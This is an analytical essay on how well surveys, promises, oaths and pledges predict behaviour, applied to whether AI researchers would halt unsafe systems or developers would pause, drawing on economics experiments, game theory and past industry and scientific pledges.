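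John List and Craig Gallet pooled 29 studies in 2001 and found less bias for private goods than for public ones. Murphy, Allen and colleagues rechecked that analysis in *A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation* (2005). The finding about private goods held up, but some of the other results depended on a few unusual observations. Murphy and colleagues then assembled 83 comparisons from 28 studies that asked for hypothetical and real payments in the same way. The median ratio of hypothetical to real payments was 1.35, where 1 means no bias. The mean was 2.60 because a few ratios were very large, the largest being 25.

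Atozou, Tamini and colleagues (2020) found similar results in a later and larger analysis, *Factors Explaining Hypothetical Bias*, with a median hypothetical bias of 1.41 and a mean of 2.11 across 462 observations from 87 studies. The median was about the same for public and private goods, and they note that earlier reviews disagree about which kind has more bias. This disagreement matters here because stopping an unsafe AI system is a public good in the economist's sense, in that everyone benefits while the person who does it bears the burden.

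The bias seems to grow with the amount at stake. In the model that Murphy and colleagues fitted, people who say they would pay $10 actually pay about that much, but a stated $21.50 is 1.5 times the actual payment, and a stated $32.50 is twice the actual payment. The largest hypothetical value in their data was only about $300. A practitioner who halts a major release may be risking a career, and there is no good reason to extend the curve that far, although the trend suggests that stated intentions would be less reliable at higher stakes.

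Some recent experiments, including tests of patience and willingness to take risks, have found no average difference between real and hypothetical stakes. Fitzgerald (2024), in *Identifying the Impact of Hypothetical Stakes on Experimental Outcomes and Treatment Effects*, argues that even if the averages match, people may respond differently to a change in circumstances when the stakes are real. Suppose researchers ask AI staff whether they would report a danger, and then whether they would if the law protected them from dismissal. The survey could get the overall reporting rate right and still be wrong about how much the protection would help. Oelrich's result on fear of retaliation suggests that this is a real possibility.

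### Where stated choices hold up

The most encouraging evidence comes from voting. Some Swiss municipalities used to hold referendums on individual immigrants' applications for citizenship, and voters received a leaflet describing each applicant. Jens Hainmueller, Dominik Hangartner and Teppei Yamamoto showed survey respondents similar profiles of imaginary applicants and reported in 2015 that the applicants' characteristics influenced respondents' choices much as they had influenced the real votes. The match was best when respondents compared two applicants side by side. These results show that people weigh considerations similarly in a survey and in a polling booth, but not that they would act when doing so would harm them.

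Economists can also reduce the bias by changing how they ask. In Atozou and colleagues' data, the median ratio was 1.08 when researchers used a technique meant to reduce the bias and 1.58 when they didn't. Penn and Hu (2018), in *Understanding hypothetical bias*, found that several such techniques work. Researchers can have respondents choose between options, warn them that people tend to overstate, persuade them that their answers will have consequences, or ask afterwards how certain they are. A certainty question would be easy to add to a poll of AI staff, and counting only those who are "completely certain" that they would resign would probably predict resignations better than counting everyone who said they would.

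These results suggest that stated and actual behaviour are closest when the choice is familiar, acting requires little sacrifice, nobody is watching, and the question closely matches the decision. All of these conditions held for the Swiss voters, but almost none hold for an engineer deciding whether to halt a training run, since the situation is new, the sacrifice is large, and the manager and colleagues will know who did it. Survey designers can fully control only how closely the question matches the decision, and "resign or threaten to resign" combines two different decisions.

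Persuading people to intend something changes their behaviour less than it changes their intentions. In 2002, Paschal Sheeran reviewed earlier meta-analyses and put the average correlation between intentions and later behaviour at about 0.53, which is high for psychology. But the same habits could produce both the intention and the behaviour, so in 2006 Thomas Webb and Sheeran examined 47 experiments that had succeeded in changing people's intentions. On average, intentions shifted by 0.66 of a standard deviation and behaviour by 0.36. So a campaign that makes researchers more determined to stop unsafe systems would probably change what they do, but by less than a survey taken straight afterwards would suggest.

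### Whether an overstated intention can still predict

Exaggerated statements can still be useful for prediction. If everyone said they would give twice as much to charity as they gave, their statements would still rank them perfectly by how much they gave. For predicting who will stop a system, the average exaggeration matters less than the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely people who would stop it are to say so than people who wouldn't. Most of the experiments above can't be used to estimate this ratio because they asked one group and observed another.

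They do set a ceiling, however. Let *s* be the share who say they would act and *a* the share who do, with *a* smaller than *s*. The statement is most informative if everyone who acts is among those who said they would. In that case:

chance that someone who says so will act = *a* ÷ *s*

likelihood ratio = (1 − *a*) ÷ (*s* − *a*)

In Palermo, 86% of students said they would refuse (*s*) and 21% did (*a*). Even on this most favourable assumption, only 24% of those who said they would refuse would have done so, compared with 21% of all students. The likelihood ratio is therefore at most about 1.2. In Amsterdam, 65% said they would report the experimenter and 9% did, so the ratio is at most about 1.6. These limits treat the two groups as interchangeable and ignore sampling error, but they show that when most people say they would act, saying so is weak evidence that a person will.

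The likelihood ratio can be higher for a statement that fewer people make. If 31% of people say they would resign and 5% actually would, it could be as high as 3.7, but it may be much lower.

Health researchers have tested how well people's stated choices predict their behavior. In a discrete choice experiment, respondents choose repeatedly between imagined options, such as vaccines with different side effects, and a statistical model then predicts what each person will actually do. *Prediction accuracy of discrete choice experiments in health-related research* (Zhang, Ho and colleagues, 2025) pooled ten studies that checked these predictions against the same people's real choices. The predictions were correct for 89% of the people who took up the treatment or service, but for only 52% of those who didn't.

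A prediction that someone will act therefore has a likelihood ratio of 0.89 ÷ 0.48, or about 1.9, and a prediction that they won't has one of 0.11 ÷ 0.52, or about 0.2. Starting from a 10% base rate, the first raises the chance to 17% and the second lowers it to 2%. Results varied widely between studies, and in an earlier review of six studies, the prediction was right for only 34% of the people who didn't act, instead of 52%. Still, as in the invented example earlier, a "yes" is weak evidence, much weaker than a "no". Getting vaccinated also benefits the person who does it, so a "yes" is probably even weaker evidence when acting is a sacrifice.

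### Discounting the 31%

It is tempting to use these ratios to correct the 31% of machine-learning researchers who said in 2019 that they would resign or threaten to over autonomous weapons. The calculation is a single division:

discounted share = stated share ÷ ratio of stated to actual

| Where the ratio comes from | Stated | Actual | Ratio | 31% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Willingness to pay, median (Murphy and colleagues) | – | – | 1.35 | 23% |
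| Willingness to pay, mean (Murphy and colleagues) | – | – | 2.60 | 12% |
| Refusing the experimenter, Palermo | 86% | 21% | 4.1 | 8% |
| Reporting the experimenter, Amsterdam | 64.5% | 9.4% | 6.9 | 5% |
| Refusing to answer a harassing question | 68% | 0% | – | 0% |

Of the 95 or so researchers behind the 31%, the mildest discount leaves about 70 and the Amsterdam discount leaves about 14.

Neither figure is a forecast of what AI staff would do. The 1.35 compares sums of money, not numbers of people. Murphy and colleagues excluded 13 studies that reported only the percentage of people who said yes, though those studies would have been more relevant here. The Amsterdam ratio does concern people, but they were students with no relevant expertise who had a few minutes to react to a stranger. AI researchers might be more likely to act than the students were because they would have weeks to think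 and colleagues to talk to, or less likely because they would have salaries and careers to lose.

Correcting the survey figure by dividing percentages assumes that a group in which 31% say they would act exaggerates by the same factor as one in which 65% say so. Applying the correction to the odds is equally defensible, and with the Amsterdam figures it turns 31% into less than 3%. But people who choose a drastic option like resigning may have thought harder about it than people who say they would fill in a form, in which case both methods discount too much.

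The 23% and 5% figures differ by a factor of about five, far more than sampling error could explain. Some of that range comes from not knowing which experiment AI companies most resemble, but some is probably real variation that a better survey wouldn't remove. In Palermo, the refusal rate rose from 21% to 76% when two people in the room objected first. Similarly, the same research team might have almost no resignations if its members each decide alone, but many if two respected colleagues have just refused in a meeting.

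## When a promise carries information and when it changes behaviour

A pledge could be better evidence than a survey answer of who will stop an unsafe AI system, either because people who would stop it are more likely to pledge or because pledging makes people more likely to stop it. Economists have a theory of when nonbinding statements are believable, and they have tested promises in the laboratory. Promises between individuals work better than the theory predicts, but the theory predicts fairly well when announcing an intention helps.

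### What a free statement can convey

Cheap talk is a statement that carries no direct penalty for the speaker and binds nobody. Survey answers are close to pure cheap talk, while signing an open letter may annoy the signer's employer. Farrell and Rabin (1996) argue in *Cheap Talk* that such statements are informative when the speaker would lose by misleading the listener. In their example, a firm has a demanding job and an easy one, and only the applicant knows how able she is. She will describe her ability truthfully if she would be miserable in the wrong job. But if she wants the demanding job regardless, because it pays better, she will claim high ability either way, and the firm learns nothing.

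Suppose an AI company is hiring someone to hold stop authority and asks candidates whether they would halt a dangerous training run. If the post is prestigious, everyone will say yes, so a yes has a likelihood ratio of 1 and doesn't help the company identify who would halt the run. Candidates who wouldn't halt it have little reason to pretend otherwise if the post brings long hours and unpopularity.

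In most real cases the two sides' interests overlap only partly. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, showed that a speaker can then convey something, but only in broad categories. Suppose a company knows how risky its model is on a scale from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely. A regulator wants to impose restrictions exactly as strong as the risk, and the company wants them weaker by an amount *b*. If the regulator believed exact figures, the company would always report a lower one. With *b* = 0.1, though, the company can credibly report whether the risk is above or below 0.7:

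- If the report is "below", the regulator imposes restrictions of 0.35, the middle of the range from 0 to 0.7.
- If the report is "above", it imposes 0.85, the middle of the range from 0.7 to 1.
- A company whose risk is exactly 0.7 would like restrictions of 0.6, which is equally far from both, so it has no reason to lie. Companies with lower risks prefer 0.35, and companies with higher risks prefer 0.85.

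In this version of the model, the number of categories is the largest whole number *n* for which

2*n*(*n* − 1)*b* < 1

That gives seven categories when *b* is 0.01, three when it is 0.05, two when it is 0.1, and only one when it is 0.25 or more, in which case the report is worthless. (The general theorem is right, although Kono and Kandori (2021) had to repair its proof.)

A vague risk rating may be as precise as an unverified report can be while remaining credible, so it isn't necessarily evasive. "Below" covers 70% of the scale and "above" only 30%, so a report of "above", which goes against the company's interest, is more informative.

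### Two developers deciding whether to pause

A promise to pause is about what the speaker will do, so the listener also has to ask whether the speaker will still want to pause when the time comes. Farrell and Rabin call a statement *self-committing* if the speaker would want to carry it out once the listener believed it, and *self-signalling* if the speaker wants the listener to believe it only when it is true.

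Suppose two developers, A and B, each decide whether to pause. The payoffs are invented, with A's first:

| | B pauses | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A continues** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B pauses, A gets 4 by continuing and 3 by pausing. If B continues, A gets 1 by continuing and 0 by pausing. B faces the same choice, so each does better by continuing whatever the other does, although they both prefer both pausing to both continuing. This is the prisoner's dilemma. A's promise to pause fails both tests, because A has no reason to keep it and wants B to believe it whether or not A plans to pause.

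The payoff for continuing alone might be 2 instead of 4, perhaps because customers would shun a company that raced ahead, or because its managers fear what they would be building. If B pauses, A then gets 3 by pausing and 2 by continuing, so A wants to keep its promise if it expects B to pause too. If *p* is the chance that B pauses, A expects 3*p* from pausing and 2*p* + (1 − *p*) from continuing, so pausing is better whenever *p* is above one half. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story about two hunters who can catch a stag only together.

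The promise is now self-committing but still not self-signalling. If A secretly plans to continue, it gets 2 if B pauses and 1 if B continues, so it will promise whatever makes B pause. Robert Aumann argued in 1990 that this makes such promises worthless. Farrell and Rabin found the argument strong but suspected that talking would still help a good deal.

Experiments have mostly supported Farrell and Rabin. *Communication in Games*, Agranov's review of this research, reports that letting one player announce an intention is highly effective in stag hunts where both players gain equally from cooperating. In prisoner's dilemmas, players who can only announce an intended action cooperate little or no more than players who can't communicate. Announcements also did little in a version of the stag hunt where only one player gained from the better outcome. This last result is discouraging if a pause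 would mainly help whichever developer is behind.

It would therefore be useful to know which game AI developers are in. Executives' statements that they can't slow down alone are consistent with both games, because a developer that pauses alone gets 0 in either. The games differ in what a developer would do if its rivals had already paused, so an executive who said "we would stop too" would tell us more, though the executive would still give up nothing by saying it.

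### Paying for credibility

People can make a statement more believable by doing something that insincere people would not find worthwhile. Michael Spence developed this idea, known as the costly signal, in the 1970s. The act must be a greater loss for the insincere than for the sincere. Suppose an engineer gains 10, in respect and job offers, from being known as someone who would stop an unsafe system. Giving up a bonus to press a safety objection feels like a loss of 6 to engineers who care about the objection and 15 to those who don't. Only the first group will do it, so the sacrifice identifies them. If the bonus were a third as large, the losses would be 2 and 5, both groups would give it up, and the sacrifice would no longer distinguish them.

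Another way is to change one's future incentives. Thomas Schelling argued in 1960 that people can gain by visibly removing their own options, as when an army burns the bridge behind it so that the enemy knows it can't retreat. In the prisoner's dilemma above, each developer could deposit a bond that it forfeits if it continues. With a bond of 2, continuing alone yields 2 instead of 4, and continuing alongside the rival yields −1 instead of 1. Any bond above 1 makes pausing the better choice whatever the rival does. However, someone would have to be able to tell whether a training run had stopped, and hold the money beyond the developers' reach.

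In the prisoner's dilemma, a developer shouldn't post the bond alone, because its rival would continue and collect 4, leaving the developer with 0 instead of 1. In the stag hunt, one bond is enough, because a rival who sees that the developer is certain to pause does better by pausing too. So whether a developer should bind itself unilaterally depends on what its rival gains by continuing after the developer has stopped.

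### Whether people keep promises they could safely break

According to the theory so far, an anonymous promise that conflicts with the speaker's interest should have no effect. Charness and Dufwenberg tested this in *Promises and Partnership* (2006) with pairs of students in California. Player A could end the game, leaving each player with $5, or trust player B. If A trusted B, B could either keep $14 and leave A with nothing, or take $10 and roll a die that gave A $12 five times out of six and nothing otherwise. Rolling the die therefore cost B $4. If A received nothing, A couldn't tell whether B had kept the $14 or the die had come up badly, much as outsiders often can't tell whether a company tested its model properly.

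In some sessions, B could first send A a written message. The share of Bs who chose to roll was 44% without messages and 67% with them. When Charness and Dufwenberg raised the payoff for not trusting to $7 each, the share was 25% without messages and 49% with them.

Across both versions, 79% of the Bs who promised to cooperate did so, compared with 33% of those who could send a message but made no promise. Screening alone could explain that gap, but not the rise in the overall cooperation rate from 34% without messages to 57% with them, because sorting the cooperative from the selfish doesn't change how many people cooperate. If we assume that the chance to write didn't affect those who made no promise, the promisers would have cooperated only about 36% of the time without that chance, which would mean that nearly all of the gap came from constraint. That assumption may be wrong, since people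 who have declined to promise may feel freer to be selfish, and the groups were small.

Being asked to behave well had no such effect. When A could send the message instead of B, 39% of Bs cooperated, no more than without messages. Pre-written promises may also be weak. In a later study by Charness and Dufwenberg, which Agranov reviews, B could send only the ready-made sentence "I promise to choose Roll", and it didn't make A noticeably more trusting. This matters for AI pledges because most of them ask people to sign text that somebody else wrote.

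*Comment on "Promises and Partnership"* reports a double-blind repeat of the experiment, with results statistically indistinguishable from the original ones. The double-blind procedure was meant to rule out the possibility that the students kept their word because the experimenters were watching.

### Promises that somebody else made

Charness and Dufwenberg thought people kept promises to avoid the guilt of disappointing someone who was counting on them. Vanberg (2008), in *Why Do People Keep Their Promises?*, found a way to separate this explanation from another, that people might simply dislike breaking their word. He had 192 students in Jena chat in pairs before learning which of the two would make the decision. The decision was the same as B's, but in euros. Vanberg then gave half of the deciders a new partner. The deciders knew about the switch and could read what someone else had promised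 the new partner, and nearly always did. The partners didn't know whether Vanberg had switched them, so they expected just as much either way.

Of the deciders who had promised to cooperate, 73% did so with their original partner, but only 54% did so with a new partner who had received the same promise from someone else. If people mainly want to avoid disappointing others, the switch shouldn't have mattered. The 54% was also about the same as the 52% who cooperated with a new partner who had been promised nothing. The students felt bound by their own promises and seemingly not at all by other people's, even when they knew that the new partner was relying on one.

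A company's promise to halt under certain conditions may outlast the chief executive who made it, and the manager who has to keep it may never have agreed to it. If managers behave like the students in Vanberg's experiment, a promise they inherit will hardly affect what they do. Having each new manager repeat the promise personally might help, though nobody has tested that in a company.

The same experiments show how informative a promise is. Each likelihood ratio below, calculated from the published counts, is the share of cooperators who had promised divided by the share of non-cooperators who had promised.

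| Experiment | Cooperated without messages | Cooperated with messages | Cooperated after promising | Cooperated after not promising | Likelihood ratio of a promise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charness and Dufwenberg, $5 for not trusting | 44% | 67% | 75% | 56% | 1.5 |
| Charness and Dufwenberg, $7 for not trusting | 25% | 49% | 83% | 16% | 5.2 |
| Vanberg, original partner | 51% | 74% | 73% | 52% | 1.2 |

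(Vanberg's figures with and without messages come from separate sessions in which nobody changed partners.)

From a base rate of 10%, a likelihood ratio of 1.2 raises the chance of cooperation to 12%, and a ratio of 5.2 raises it to 37%. Part of the difference is probably luck, since the ratio of 5.2 is based on 49 people. But promises were also more common in Vanberg's experiment, where about four in five messages contained one, against about half in the California experiments. As with survey answers, a promise that nearly everyone makes is weak evidence, so organisers who press everybody to sign a pledge should expect a ratio near the bottom of this range.

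### Talking in groups

Discussing what to do face to face increases cooperation more than exchanging written messages does. *Communication and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (Balliet, 2010) pooled 45 effects from experiments in which each person gains by being selfish but everyone loses if all are. Communication increased cooperation by about one standard deviation on average, which is a very large effect for social science. The increase was 1.21 standard deviations for face-to-face discussion and 0.46 for written messages. The effect of communication was larger in bigger groups, which is mildly encouraging for collective action among staff. David Sally's 1995 review of experiments going back to 1958 also found that communication increases cooperation.

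Promises may account for only part of the improvement. In *The Sources of the Communication Gap*, He, Offerman and van de Ven (2015) found that face-to-face talk raised cooperation by 56 percentage points. They attributed roughly 74% of this to people working out how cooperative their partner was and adjusting their own behaviour, which leaves about 15 points for promises and everything else. This seems to conflict with the California experiments, where constraint appeared to explain most of the effect, but the students there had less chance to judge each other than people in a conversation do. A had only B's written note to go on, and B learned nothing about A. Colleagues who have argued about safety over many lunches may know quite well who would object to a launch, and an anonymous tally of signatures leaves out that knowledge.

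Differences between participants make talk less effective. In one experiment that Agranov reviews, discussion raised contributions to a shared project when people differed either in their resources or in how much they would benefit, but not when they differed in both, as AI developers do.

Experiments in which participants play rival firms are closer to the position of AI companies, although they study collusion on prices. One-way announcements of future prices have small and usually temporary effects, while open discussion among all the firms leads to higher prices and profits. In one study, prices tended to fall again in rounds when the participants couldn't talk. If the pattern carries over, publishing a safety policy and hoping that rivals follow will do less than meeting regularly to agree on a pause. Competition law makes such meetings awkward, since it discourages rivals from discussing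 prices on the grounds that talking can help them coordinate.

Often, though, only one person needs to act. In the volunteer's dilemma, a group needs one member to do a burdensome task, everyone would rather someone else did it, and the worst result is that nobody does. Agranov describes an experiment with groups of three in which one member could announce whether they would volunteer. Most announced that they wouldn't, and this usually prompted one of the others to step in. By contrast, if an engineer says loudly that they would halt a dangerous test, colleagues may reasonably leave it to that engineer, and if the engineer was exaggerating, the promise has made a stop less likely.

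### Oaths

Zickfeld, Ścigała and colleagues (2024), in *I Solemnly Swear I'm Up To Good*, ran a much larger test of whether committing to behave well changes what people do. They paid 21,506 people in Britain and the United States to sort numbers, then asked them to report their earnings. A 35% tax on the reported amount went to the Red Cross, so people could keep more by reporting less. The researchers randomly assigned participants to no oath or one of 21 oaths, and about 98% of those who saw an oath accepted it.

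People who saw no oath reported 82.3% of their income on average, and people who saw one reported 86.2%, a small effect of 0.09 standard deviations. Because the researchers chose who would see an oath, the difference reflects the oath constraining behaviour rather than screening for honest people. Almost everyone accepted the oath, so knowing that someone had taken it would barely help to predict whether they were honest.

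The most effective wording named the exact act, promising honest information "when reporting my final income from the sorting task". It raised the reported share by 8.5 points, or 7.4 after correcting for the luck of being the best of 21, and the proportion of people who under-reported fell from 31% to 19%. Oaths that appealed to the participant's honest character or the trust of fellow citizens had no clear effect. The differences between wordings are only suggestive, because none was reliably better than a plain promise to be honest once the researchers allowed for the number of comparisons.

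The timing of the oath also mattered. People who took an oath just before reporting their income declared 87.4% of it, while those who took one before the sorting task declared 85.0%. The task took at most two minutes, yet the earlier oath improved on no oath by only about half as much. An engineer who signs a statement of values on joining a company may not face a dangerous launch for years. An oath taken at the launch meeting, naming the test result that would stop the launch, would be much more like the oaths that worked.

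Zickfeld and colleagues also asked several groups to predict the results, and no group picked the most effective oath. Even the researchers who had chosen the oaths made predictions that were almost unrelated to the actual ranking (a correlation of 0.07). People who draft AI pledges probably can't tell which wording will work by reading it either.

Participants earned £0.49 on average, and a typical participant could gain about 17 pence by lying. Earlier research gives little reason to expect bigger effects when more is at stake. A meta-analysis of 124 effects of oaths, pledges and honour codes, which Zickfeld and colleagues cite, found an average effect of 0.27 standard deviations, or as little as 0.14 after correction for unpublished failures. Field trials against tax evasion, exam cheating and insurance fraud have had mixed or null results.

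### Promising only if others do

A conditional pledge removes the risk of pausing alone. Suppose the two developers in the prisoner's dilemma can sign a binding agreement to pause that takes effect only if both sign. A developer that signs gets 3 if its rival also signs, and 1 if the rival doesn't, because the agreement never takes effect and both continue. A developer that refuses gets 1 either way. Signing therefore can't leave a developer worse off than refusing, whereas an unconditional promise to pause could leave it with 0.

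*Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* applies this idea to staff. It proposes that if at least *N* employees at each frontier company sign a pledge, every signer will stop working on advancing AI models for at least *K* months. The post leaves both numbers open. Signers could take a holiday, a sabbatical or unpaid leave, walk out against company policy, or come to work and refuse to do anything except safety research. Until the condition was met, a website would keep their names confidential and show how many people had signed at each company, without naming the companies.

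This addresses the fear of being the only one to leave, but not the temptation to let others do it, because the pledge isn't binding. Once the condition is met, a researcher who stays at work keeps their salary and still benefits from whatever the walkout achieves. The condition also depends on how many people sign, not how many leave. If *N* were 100 and signers kept their word as often as the California promisers did, about 79 people per company would leave. But those students were giving up only $4, while the researchers would be giving up their salaries.

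According to the post, even an untriggered pledge would be a stronger statement than an open letter, because signers accept a personal sacrifice. How much stronger depends on how likely they think the sacrifice is. Suppose a walkout would set a researcher back $100,000 in pay and prospects. If they see a 1% chance that enough others will sign, signing has an expected cost of $1,000, and at a 50% chance it is $50,000. Early signatures would therefore be little evidence of commitment, and signatures added when the totals were near *N* would be much better evidence. The post's proposal would let people revoke their pledge if their circumstances changed. A fall in the totals as the threshold approached would be a useful warning that some signers had never meant it.

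Requiring *N* signatures at every company makes a walkout more effective but less likely. The post provisionally lists seven companies. If each had an 80% chance of reaching *N*, independently of the others, all seven would do so only 21% of the time. Dropping the two Chinese companies would raise that to 33%, though American staff might then refuse to sign because Chinese rivals would carry on. The companies' chances wouldn't be independent, since rising totals at one would encourage staff at the others to sign, so these figures are probably too low.

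Verification is difficult both before and after the pledge is triggered. Like the proposed survey, the website would struggle to confirm where people work without alerting their employers. If outsiders or insincere employees inflated the totals, they could trigger the pledge when too few people were ready to act. The names would then become public, and employers would know whom to punish before anyone knew how many would really leave. After the trigger, someone would have to check that signers had stopped, which is fairly easy for people on leave but much harder for those who stay in the office and say they are now doing only safety research.

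A walkout is worth the sacrifice only if it also slows the companies down. One reader of the post objected that progress may depend more on computing power and data than on researchers. The author replied that the companies still need their researchers but conceded that a walkout may soon be unable to have a major impact. If so, waiting for more signatures makes the pledge safer for signers but less useful.

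Retaliation would hurt some researchers more than others. The post cites an estimate that about two thirds of the top AI researchers in the United States studied elsewhere, mostly in China and India. Some have since become citizens or permanent residents, but others depend on H-1B visas. A visa holder who is dismissed has only 60 days to find a new sponsor, so one dismissed at the start of a three-month walkout could have to leave the country before it ended. Staff at Chinese companies might face government scrutiny as well as dismissal. Because people in either position would risk more by signing, their signatures would be stronger evidence of commitment than a signature from a citizen with savings, and their refusal to sign would be weak evidence that they were unconcerned.

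## The record of pledges in other industries and in science

The promises in those experiments involved small sums and lasted minutes. Companies, governments and scientists have made promises with far more at stake, and enough time has passed to check whether some of them were kept. The most useful studies compare those who promised with similar parties who didn't, because a whole industry can improve for reasons unrelated to a pledge.

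### A safety code for chemical companies

In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Favourable opinion of the American chemical industry fell from 30% to 14% between 1980 and 1990, and polls suggested that most people didn't distinguish one chemical company from another. The industry's main trade association responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, a set of ten principles and six codes that every member had to adopt. The codes required companies to run a waste reduction programme, for example, but let them decide how much waste to cut. Companies assessed their own progress, and during the 1990s the association expelled no members for falling short.

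King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, compared members of the Responsible Care program with other American chemical companies, using the toxic emissions that plants must report to the government. Their data covered 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and calculated how far each plant's emissions were above or below the level expected for its size and line of business.

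Companies that polluted more than their peers were more likely to be members, so joining was mild evidence that a company was a heavier polluter, the opposite of what the public might have assumed. One reason may be that dirtier companies had more to gain from looking respectable. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, adds that the whole industry often bears the harm when self-regulation fails, which tempts each company to leave the effort to others.

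Members also improved no faster than non-members in any of King and Lenox's models. In the simpler models, they improved more slowly. The difference was no longer statistically significant when each company or plant was in effect compared with itself, but that comparison relies only on companies that joined or left after 1990.

Toxicity-weighted emissions across the industry fell by nearly half over the period. After 1990, non-members cut their emissions faster than before, while members continued at about their old pace. Someone who looked only at the members' large cuts could easily have credited the code by mistake. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may even have helped by directing critics' attention to non-members.

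Members may have reported their emissions more scrupulously than non-members, which would make them look dirtier by comparison than they were. The codes also covered accidents, which are too rare to compare in this way.

### Emission targets that fell due in 2020

A target with a number and a date should be easier to check than a code of practice. Xiaoyan Jiang, Shawn Kim and Shirley Lu examined 1,041 companies with emission targets ending in 2020 and published the results in *Nature Climate Change* in January 2025. They found that 633 met their targets, 88 missed them, and 320 stopped mentioning them.

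Finnair was in the last group. According to Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025), by 2020 the airline's financial statements no longer mentioned its target for that year. Finnair had replaced it with two new targets, for 2025 and 2045.

The failure rate depends heavily on how one counts the targets that disappeared. Among companies that reported an outcome, 12% failed. Counting every target that disappeared as a failure raises the rate to 39%.

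Companies had little reason to fear missing their targets. Jiang, Kim and Lu found that announcing a target improved a company's press coverage and environmental ratings, but they detected no reaction from investors or the media when companies missed one. The press covered only three of the 88 failures. NewClimate Institute likewise complains in *To make progress on climate we need to hold companies to account* that companies win recognition for ambitious-sounding targets while few people check whether they deliver.

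The study checks whether companies met their own targets but doesn't compare them with companies that had none, so it can't show whether setting a target reduced emissions. The 61% success rate is probably inflated too, because the pandemic cut many companies' emissions in 2020.

### A statement about the purpose of a corporation

In August 2019 the Business Roundtable, an association of American chief executives, announced that companies should deliver value to employees, customers, suppliers and communities as well as shareholders. The statement had 181 signatories. Bebchuk and Tallarita (2022), in *Will Corporations Deliver Value to All Stakeholders?*, followed the 128 signatory companies that were publicly traded in the United States for two years and read more than 600 corporate documents.

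Many of these companies updated their governance guidelines in that time, but almost none changed how they described the company's purpose. Most of the updated guidelines reaffirmed that shareholders come first. Shareholders of 26 companies filed proposals about putting the statement into practice. All 26 companies opposed them, and most said that signing hadn't required any changes. No company began basing its directors' pay on how it treated anyone other than shareholders.

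Bebchuk and Tallarita conclude that the statement was mostly for show. It clearly didn't change the signers' formal rules. But a company might have seen no need for changes either because its promise was empty or because it already treated its workers and customers well, and we can't tell which from governance documents. Their evidence on these 128 companies also includes no comparison with companies that didn't sign.

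Dammann and Lawrence (2024) made that comparison and found that the signers already had better ratings in 2019 on employees, communities, human rights and emissions. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, signers were also slightly more likely than other public companies to end their business in Russia. But signers were mostly very large companies, which probably face more public pressure, so signing may have little predictive value of its own. Still, both sets of findings can be true, because signing may have identified companies that behaved a little better without changing how they behaved.

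### Separating screening from constraint in a monetary treaty

The political science debate over screening and constraint was about Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's treaty. A government that accepts it promises not to restrict payments for current transactions, so that importers can get the currency to pay foreign bills. Acceptance is voluntary and permanent. Simmons (2000), in *International Law and State Behavior*, explains that the Fund offers no direct reward for accepting and rarely punishes violations. She argues that governments comply mainly to protect their reputation with investors and traders.

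The data cover up to 133 countries from 1967 to 1997. Countries that had accepted the obligation imposed restrictions in 26% of their yearly observations, compared with 76% for other countries. A signature was quite informative, since signatories account for 71% of the observations without restrictions and 21% of those with them, a likelihood ratio of about 3.4.

That says nothing yet about whether signing caused the difference. A standard analysis estimates something like this:

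tendency to restrict = baseline + effect of signing + measured factors + unmeasured factors

The estimated effect of signing is right only if the unmeasured factors are unrelated to the decision to sign. Governments that are more determined to open their economies may be both more likely to sign and less likely to impose restrictions. The estimate would then include the effect of determination as well as any effect of signing. Controlling for economic growth or trade doesn't solve this if nobody can measure determination.

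The timing suggests that the problem was real. Among countries that eventually signed, von Stein found that the share with restrictions fell from 70% to 31% in the few years before signing. The Fund generally urged governments to remove their restrictions before making the legal commitment. She therefore modelled signing and restricting together, allowing the unmeasured influences on each to be correlated. For signatories the correlation was −0.53, so countries more eager to sign than their measured characteristics predicted were also less inclined to restrict payments.

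Simmons and her co-author Daniel Hopkins replied that governments might have removed restrictions early because they planned to sign, in which case some of the apparent screening was constraint. They also showed that one variable in the new model predicted signing almost perfectly, which makes the model's estimates unreliable, and that much of the reduction in the effect came from accounting for time differently. They instead paired each signatory with a similar non-signatory that had the same recent record on restrictions. This avoids many statistical assumptions, but it can match countries only on measured characteristics.

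Braumoeller, Marra and colleagues (2018) reanalyzed the same data in *Flexible Causal Inference for Political Science*, using a model that allows for unmeasured factors but makes less rigid assumptions about them. They concluded that both sides had been partly right.

| Analysis | How it deals with selection | Estimated fall in the chance of restrictions |
|---|---|---|
| Simmons | Controls for measured factors | Up to 27 points |
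| von Stein | Models signing and restricting together | 13 points in the first year after lifting restrictions, then almost none |
| *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* | Pairs signatories with similar non-signatories | 24 points in the year after signing (95% interval 4 to 43) |
| Braumoeller and colleagues | Joint model with looser assumptions | 6 points for signatories, and 10.5 for non-signatories if they had signed |

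The raw gap between signatories and others is 50 points. If the last two estimates are the limits of the plausible range, constraint accounts for between an eighth and a half of the gap. The lower figure seems the better guess because it allows for unmeasured factors, though it also depends on modelling choices. The effect was modest but lasted about a decade, longer than either side had thought.

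Braumoeller and colleagues also found that, among signatories, the unmeasured factors that made signing more likely were associated with *more* restrictions later. They suggest that changes of government may explain this. That would fit Vanberg's finding that people feel bound by their own promises but hardly at all by promises they inherit.

### Scientists who agreed to stop

Scientific moratoria are closer to a promise to halt a training run, because scientists agree not to do a particular kind of experiment.

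In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. One kind would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and the other would put DNA from animal viruses into bacteria. The pause lasted until February 1975, when a conference at Asilomar in California replaced it with safety rules. Any laboratory with the new techniques could have broken the pause, but Berg later wrote that everyone observed it. It delayed work in a very competitive field by about seven months, including the signatories' own. A scientist would have gained little by breaking it secretly, because scientists get credit by publishing, and publishing would have exposed the breach.

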